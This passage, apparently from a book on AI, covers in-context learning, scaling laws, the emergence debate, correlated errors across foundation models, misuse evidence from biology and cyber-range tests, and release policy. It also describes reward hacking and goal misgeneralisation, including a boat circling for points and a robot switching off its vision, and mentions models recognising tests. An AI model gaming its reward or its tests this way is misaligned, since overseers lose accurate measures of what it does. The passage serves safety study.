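The first pretrained transformers still needed separate training for each task. In 2018, BERT learned to fill in words removed from sentences, and the first GPT learned to predict the next word. Developers then fine-tuned such a model, meaning they continued its training on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes this as a quick route to high accuracy on a new task. But someone still had to choose the task and assemble the examples.

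Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that fine-tuning required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. They also worried that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow set of examples could lead it to exploit accidental patterns, so its benchmark score might exaggerate its real skill. The pneumonia network's shortcut in the hospitals' X-rays was the same problem. People need far fewer examples, and can often do a new language task after one sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

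Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues then tested it without changing any weights. They described each task in the prompt, sometimes with examples:

> house → maison
>
> flower → fleur
>
> bread →

The most likely continuation is "pain", the French word for bread. The IBM translator of about 1990 also learned from paired texts, but its developers had designed it only to translate, and it could do nothing else. A GPT-3 user could switch the model from translating to unscrambling words by typing different examples.

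Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt gave only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one example, and a few-shot prompt usually contained 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with a zero-shot prompt, 68.0% with a one-shot prompt and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The few-shot score was the best then reported for any model, including fine-tuned ones, that answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 did much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

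The approach had looked unpromising a year earlier, when a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-3 scored about 30%, though specialised systems that looked up documents scored over 40%. Larger models also generally gained more from the examples.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the process more broadly as pattern completion, which covers both. The difference matters for estimating the limits of a model's abilities. If the model only recognises tasks, its abilities should stay fairly close to what people have written down, but if it can learn from the prompt, a user might teach it something that appears nowhere in the training data.

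### What a scaling law predicts

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased its parameters, its training text or the computation they spent on it. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A basic scaling law has the form

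L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

C is the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. L∞ is a floor that no increase in C can lower, a is a constant, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor. For language models, α is small. If α is 0.05, doubling C removes about 3.4% of the loss above the floor, and multiplying C by 1,000 removes about 29%.

Parameters and data also have to grow together. A common version of the law gives each its own term:

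L(N, D) = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and each term has its own constants. If N is too small, extra text hardly helps because the network cannot represent what the text contains. If D is too small, many of the parameters are wasted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can change from one range to another, so such a law describes the models researchers have measured and is not a universal theorem.

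Even so, it let developers use a series of cheap training runs to estimate the average loss of a very expensive one. But the average loss over all kinds of text is a poor guide to any single ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the single-digit answer to a sum, that a network guesses these digits at random, and that a larger network gets them all right. The loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0, but the average loss over the whole text drops by only 0.00023, so a developer watching the average would not notice that the model had learned arithmetic.

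Two models can have nearly the same loss but different abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian text. They trained one version only on the new language and another with 20% English mixed in. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. Training without English had nearly destroyed the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

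### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that predictable loss drove investment in larger models, while unpredictable abilities made it hard to foresee the effects of releasing them. They compared this with weather forecasting, where a forecaster can know a season's average temperature quite well and still be wrong about a particular day.

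Their clearest example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, behaved similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing gives a score of 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues also found that larger language models worked better as simple recommendation systems, although nobody had designed them for that.

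None of these abilities is dangerous, but the researchers worried that a harmful ability might appear in the same way, after tests of smaller models had shown no sign of it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls such abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. Wei catalogued 137 examples.

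Experts could easily misread a model's failure at a task. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its design, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, or its training task, and they proposed training a model of the same size with a different design. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

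In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. If an answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The table gives this probability for ten-token answers.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
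|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 99% seems to fail for a long time and then learn the task quickly. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% success rate will probably score zero on 100 questions, so a researcher may conclude that it cannot do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models of several sizes add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with size when they gave credit only for a perfect answer, but the same answers improved steadily with size when they counted how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking. One required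 an exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only when the model rated the right option most probable. They also produced a jump in an ordinary network that read handwritten digits by counting it as successful only if it got several digits right in a row.

The formula is a simplification, as they acknowledged, because errors are not independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most of the risk of error lies in a few key tokens, while the rest are almost always predictable. If two tokens in ten are right 90% of the time and the other eight 99.9% of the time, the whole answer is right about 80% of the time, compared with 35% if all ten were right 90% of the time. This weakens any claim that long outputs must fail, but success still depends on several uncertain steps all going well.

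Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that the result might end fears of unpredictable emergent abilities. The paper itself was more cautious and explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Some of their objections concern the alternative measures. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so counting correct digits may reward something other than the ability to add. Wei and colleagues had found that a smoother measure, the loss on the correct answer, improved while accuracy was still flat, but they pointed out that this did not explain the jumps or predict the model size at which they would occur. On a few tasks, including one about the periodic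 table, scores jumped even with partial credit.

Later experiments, most of which Berti and colleagues review, have produced evidence on both sides. Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still saw jumps on MMLU with two continuous measures. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that a model began to learn them only when they made up more than a certain share of the text. Below that share, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. But Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, sometimes uneven change and no sharp transition.

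Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random starting weights. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some runs clearly succeeded and others clearly failed, with few in between. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trains only one model sees only one of these outcomes. Most of this evidence comes from small networks and simple tasks, because nobody can afford hundreds of runs of a leading model.

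*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The case that this suddenness comes from how abilities are measured is strong for arithmetic scored by exact match, which supplied the best-known graph. The case is weaker as a general claim about what happens inside a network.

### Why a smooth curve can still surprise a tester

A safety tester usually wants to know whether a model can complete a whole task, so a measure that gives no credit for partial success may be the right one. A program that gets only nine steps of a ten-step break-in right has failed to break in. Suppose one model gets each step right 80% of the time and its successor 95%. On a 20-step task, the success rate rises from about 1% to 36%. Each step improved only modestly, but a tester who tried the older model 50 times had a better than even chance of never seeing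 it succeed.

Schaeffer and colleagues' findings suggest that the tester should have given partial credit or run more attempts, either of which would have revealed the progress. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is practical for sums that a program can mark, but less so for a task that takes hours or needs a specialist to judge. Giving partial credit requires someone to break the task into steps, and a model may later complete it using different steps.

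Both remedies also work only if the tester has thought of the task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use "emergence" in two senses, for sudden jumps in a score and for abilities that a model's developers never explicitly trained. The mirage argument applies only to the first. An ability can improve smoothly for years and still surprise people if nobody has measured it.

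### Finding out what a model can do

The pneumonia researchers knew before training that their models would estimate a patient's risk of death, so they knew what to test. The developer of a pretrained model has no complete list of abilities to test. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks that language models could perform from a prompt. Ganguli and colleagues made the same point about harmful abilities, which a model's creators might not know about even after training it.

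A product built for one purpose could still expose the model's other abilities. AI Dungeon was a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for role play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to almost everything GPT-3 could do.

Developers therefore have to look for abilities after training, by testing the model on a list of tasks that someone thinks are important. Like the completeness checks for expert systems, these tests cover only what is on the list. Reading the weights helps no more than it did with AlexNet.

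A model's failure on a test is also hard to interpret. GPT-3's score on TriviaQA varied by seven points depending on how many examples the prompt contained, though the model itself was unchanged. In a 2023 study described by Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. A tester who gave only instructions would have concluded that the models lacked abilities that a few examples could bring out. Newer models follow instructions without examples much better, partly because developers train them further with human feedback, but the wording of a request can still affect the result.

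Sometimes nobody yet knows which prompt will bring out a model's ability. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made large models much better at reasoning problems. Wei and colleagues list GPT-3, then two years old, among the models on which this worked. Anyone who had tested its reasoning with a plain question in 2020 would have underestimated it. Testing smaller models would not have helped either, because showing a model worked examples with intermediate steps began to beat ordinary prompting only at about 100 billion parameters.

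A model that succeeds at a task can do it at least sometimes, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with that prompt and that number of attempts. Testers can learn more from a failure by trying several kinds of prompt, allowing many attempts and fine-tuning the model on the task. Even if the model still fails, this does not prove that it lacks the ability, and proving that is harder still if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

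### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures progress only while models get some of the questions right and some wrong. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues cited Gopher's 60% on MMLU as an example of a surprising ability. By the time Berti and colleagues wrote their survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which left later models at most 3.6 points to gain. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, which was better than human experts. Berti and colleagues warn that the scores they cite, including those on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, "will date quickly".

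Researchers respond by writing harder tests. Sun and Wang's analysis covers two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The first includes MMLU and GSM8K. The second uses six harder tests, including MMLU-Pro and the most difficult level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems.

When an answer counts only if every step is right, a harder test may not stay useful much longer than the one it replaces. On a ten-step task, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% as its error rate per step falls from about 21% to 1%. On a 100-step task, the same rise requires the error rate to fall from about 2.3% to 0.1%. In both cases, developers have to cut the error rate by a factor of roughly 20. Making the tasks ten times longer therefore delays the point at which the test becomes useful, but hardly changes how much improvement it can then measure. This is only a rough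 guide, because real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so their scores rise over a wider range of error rates.

Publishing a test can also spoil it as a held-out test, because its questions and answers may accidentally end up in the training data of a model trained on much of the public web. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this in 2020 and found little effect on most tests. In a few cases they thought the overlap might have inflated the score, so they marked those results with an asterisk or left them out.

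## One model behind many products: shared errors, misuse and release

Many companies build their products on the same pretrained model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) called such models "foundation models" because they are unfinished until other developers adapt them to particular tasks. Any defect in a foundation model can pass to the products built on it.

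Bommasani and colleagues saw this as the latest stage of a longer trend they called homogenisation. Statistical learning let many applications share a training method, such as logistic regression. Deep learning let them share a network design, and pretraining lets them share the trained weights. Two hospitals that build on the same language model therefore start with the same errors, whereas models fitted separately to each hospital's records would probably make somewhat different ones. By 2021 almost all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, which Google's search engine also used.

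The 2021 report compares a defect in such a model to a faulty part used in many makes of car. A pretrained model is harder to test than a car part, so companies may adopt it widely before anyone knows its flaws. Schneider points out that models with different names can also be alike, because a few organisations train most of them, often on the same data.

### Ten screeners and one applicant

Suppose ten employers use programs to screen job applications, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use copies of one program, the chance is 10%. Each employer sees the same error rate either way, so none could detect the difference from its own records.

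A small overlap in the programs' errors is enough to cause most of the harm. Suppose that 2% of suitable applicants use a page layout that every program misreads, and that the programs' other errors are independent.

| How the ten programs err | Wrong rejections by each program | Suitable applicants rejected by all ten, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | Practically none |
| With 2% of applicants misread by every program | 10% | About 20,000 |
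| Identically | 10% | 100,000 |

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

H is 1 when the overlap is what independent errors would produce. For ten copies of the screening program, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.1¹⁰, or a billion. H measures how far the overlap exceeds chance, but we still need the numerator, the actual overlap, to know how many people are harmed.

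The researchers then tested whether shared components cause shared failures. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Systems built on the same pretrained model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. Outcomes were more uniform when developers left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they fine-tuned the model. Products therefore inherit a shared model's failures less automatically than the 2021 report implied. But many products now adapt a language model only by prompting, which also leaves its weights unchanged.

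### Mistakes that different models share

An employer who worries about this could buy from a different supplier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much that would help. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models often agree by being right. On 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

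Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a good model avoids only the implausible ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Whatever the cause, a second model sold under a different brand is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes than users might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on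 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a smaller test on 46 science questions, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but too few to support firm conclusions.

Shared errors also distort testing, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

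A hiring simulation used real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom the firms were right to reject.

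A second simulation, in which each firm could hire one person, favoured uniformity in one respect. When every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got employers they liked better on average, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose among them. But this average leaves out everyone who was not hired. The firms did best with the latest models from five companies, which shared more errors than a random selection but were more accurate. An employer therefore has little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of variety, even if some variety would make applicants as a group safer.

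### One repair for every product

Sharing a model also has a safety advantage. As Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021, any improvement to a shared model can immediately benefit everything built on it. If ten screening programs are built separately, each has to be repaired separately, and some owners may never do it.

This works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because replacing the model there changes every product that calls it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can only publish a corrected version. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that nobody can ensure that others adopt the correction or install it properly. They may not know they need it. According to *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024), inherited flaws are sometimes found months or years after a model's release, and poor documentation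 makes it hard to trace which products contain it.

The original developer also needs to learn about faults found in adapted versions of the model. The 2021 report observed that companies that found a bias in their version had no automatic way to tell the developer. Ten companies might each treat the same defect as a local problem. Fixing the original model is also risky, because a correction that introduces a new fault will spread as quickly as one that works.

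### Misuse of a general-purpose model

MYCIN could only ask about a patient and recommend antibiotics, so it was of little use to a criminal. No request could have made it write a fraudulent letter or attack a computer. Pretraining gives one model a wide range of abilities, and many of them are as useful for harm as for good. The same skill can help a company find a weakness in its own network or help an attacker find it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but the underlying ability usually remains.

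A model's test scores don't measure how much it helps somebody do harm. The best direct evidence in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

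The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, 68.8% to 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also tended to get further through each task, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

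The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, whereas the benchmarks on which models excel use questions written by experts.

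So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This is evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it is compatible with a modest one or none.

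The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one project. But participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and models have improved since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

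The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtained a more worrying result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. The two findings are compatible because a language model can write most of a plan for its user but cannot do the physical lab work.

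### The cyber-range results

Computer attacks have no such physical stage, so a model can carry out the work itself. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had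 finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. Completing whole attacks is harder to attribute to luck, but the ranges were small networks with no active defenders, and the models started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also instructed the models to attack, so these tests do not measure the risk that an agent might attack without permission.

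Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a sceptical response to the alarm over Mythos. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though safeguards on GPT-5.5 may also have helped prevent harm. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, and AISI notes that some have already reported much better results in finding them. Anthropic launched a programme worth more than $100 million for this purpose when it announced Mythos Preview.

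### From GPT-2 to open weights

Developers first had to decide how to handle such risks when the models were much weaker. In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and held back the training data and the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and for society to get used to large language models. It released the full model eight months later, when testing had revealed some, but by no means all, of the model's abilities and limitations.

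A staged release delays wide access, but after the last stage the developer no longer controls the model. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and offered hosted access, in which customers send requests to the developer's computers. A host can look for signs of misuse, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A middle option is to give selected outsiders deeper access before a wider release. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that a neutral board choose those outsiders, because a developer could favour testers who were unlikely to embarrass it.

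Bommasani and colleagues favoured openness first because outside researchers can find faults that a company's own staff would not think to look for, and can check the company's claims. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that commercial suppliers neglect, which makes them less dependent on a few rich companies. On misuse, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments and other powerful attackers could build their own models anyway, so release mattered mainly for people who could use a model but not build one. They expected the harms from this group to be spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating, and judged that the benefits of openness were greater.

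That judgement was reasonable for the models of 2021, but it depends on what a person with few resources can do with a model. A model that can take over a poorly defended network would let such a person do far more than generate fake reviews. Another argument against openness is that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that cheap open models with easily bypassed safeguards leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

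The time they have depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On a broad index of abilities, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its newest estimate for cyber skills, in *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026), is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. These figures come from different tests, so the higher October figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

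A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with AISI's American counterpart, found that this Chinese model was well below the leaders in July. Its developer planned to publish the weights shortly afterwards.

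If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between August and November 2026. An average lag is a poor forecast for any one ability, and some open models may never match a given closed model at a given task. Still, a company relying on restricted access for protection probably has only months to repair its network.

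## Telling a learned system what to aim for

To make a model do what its users want, its developers have to give it an aim. In an expert system, the aim was implicit in the rules. Nobody instructed MYCIN to keep patients alive, but physicians gave it rules that they expected to have that effect. It applied those rules even in McCarthy's cholera example, where they would not have saved the patient. A learned system needs a more explicit aim, because training adjusts its parameters to improve a number, and somebody has to choose that number. The pneumonia researchers could use deaths, which hospitals record, but there is no such record of whether a news item was worth reading.

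### Engagement as a stand-in for value

Social media companies get round this with a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the one they care about. They record engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent. A ranking program predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, and adds up the predictions:

score = Σ wₖ × P(reaction k)

The weight wₖ is the importance the company gives to reaction k. In 2023 Twitter published part of its ranking system, which weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while another has chances of 2% and 1%. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, the first post scores 0.127 and the second 0.29. The second post ranks higher, although far fewer people would like it and the replies may be angry.

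*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten the ranking program would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

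The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Milli and colleagues found that users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (by 0.06), but liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the program was achieving its aim.

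What people said they wanted was also a flawed proxy. When the researchers re-ranked each user's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The study covered only about twenty tweets per person, at one point in time. Experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation.

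*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why engagement misleads. The study surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 and compared their values with those expressed in posts. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

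Likes and reposts mostly agreed with users' values, but replies agreed much less. Epstein and colleagues propose that people reply to posts that annoy them and then see more such posts because replies are weighted heavily. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

### Rewards in games

In game-playing reinforcement learning, the aim is a reward function, which gives a number for what happens at each step. A network takes in the screen and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts it to raise the average of

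r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The program plays many games, choosing its actions with some randomness. When an action leads to a larger total than the program had predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar positions. Nobody has to know how to play well, so the method can find strategies that its developers would not have thought of, including ones they would not have wanted.

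OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, their program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

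A boat can score more by circling than by racing properly. For example, using invented figures, if a boat that races properly hits 40 targets in two minutes and a circling boat hits three every 7.5 seconds, the circling boat hits 48 in the same two minutes. The training had worked in the sense that it had produced a better way to score.

DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to reward shaping, the practice of giving rewards along the way so that a program can learn before it reaches the finish by luck. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the added reward for a move is the change in value. If the value is distance along the course, a boat gains by going forward and loses as much by going back, so a full circle earns nothing (ignoring the discount factor, γ). Progress is harder to define in an office than on a racecourse.

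*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives a more general reason for caution. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if no change of strategy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the intended one. If a program can choose any strategy, including random mixtures, two reward functions that rank strategies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the program nothing to learn from. This is because average reward is a sum of how often the program meets each situation, weighted by the reward there. If two reward functions rank strategies differently and neither is constant, some shift in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. The theorem shows that a bad strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Unhackable pairs with no constant reward also exist when the range of strategies is limited.

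### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Six months before the CoastRunners report, Amodei, Olah and colleagues had sorted accidents of this kind by their causes in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They thought the public focus on superintelligent machines led to needless speculation, so they used a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
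|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, if its reward is for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

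Some obvious repairs fail. Penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, for example, would also make it resist changes by other people, as Amodei and colleagues point out. The designer wants something closer to "clean the office, subject to common sense", but in 2016 nobody knew how to put common sense into a reward function. Lenat's staff had by then spent three decades trying to write it down for Cyc.

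### The right reward and the wrong goal

A system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The program was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

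During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The pneumonia network's use of hospital markers was a similar shortcut. The CoinRun program, however, kept its skill and used it to go right instead of getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent program can cause harm only by accident.

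In another of their experiments, a program trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and its developers could have found out which it would follow only by testing that choice.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* reports that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found them elsewhere. But these researchers knew which coincidence to remove, and a larger task may contain thousands that nobody has noticed.

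### Learning the aim from comparisons

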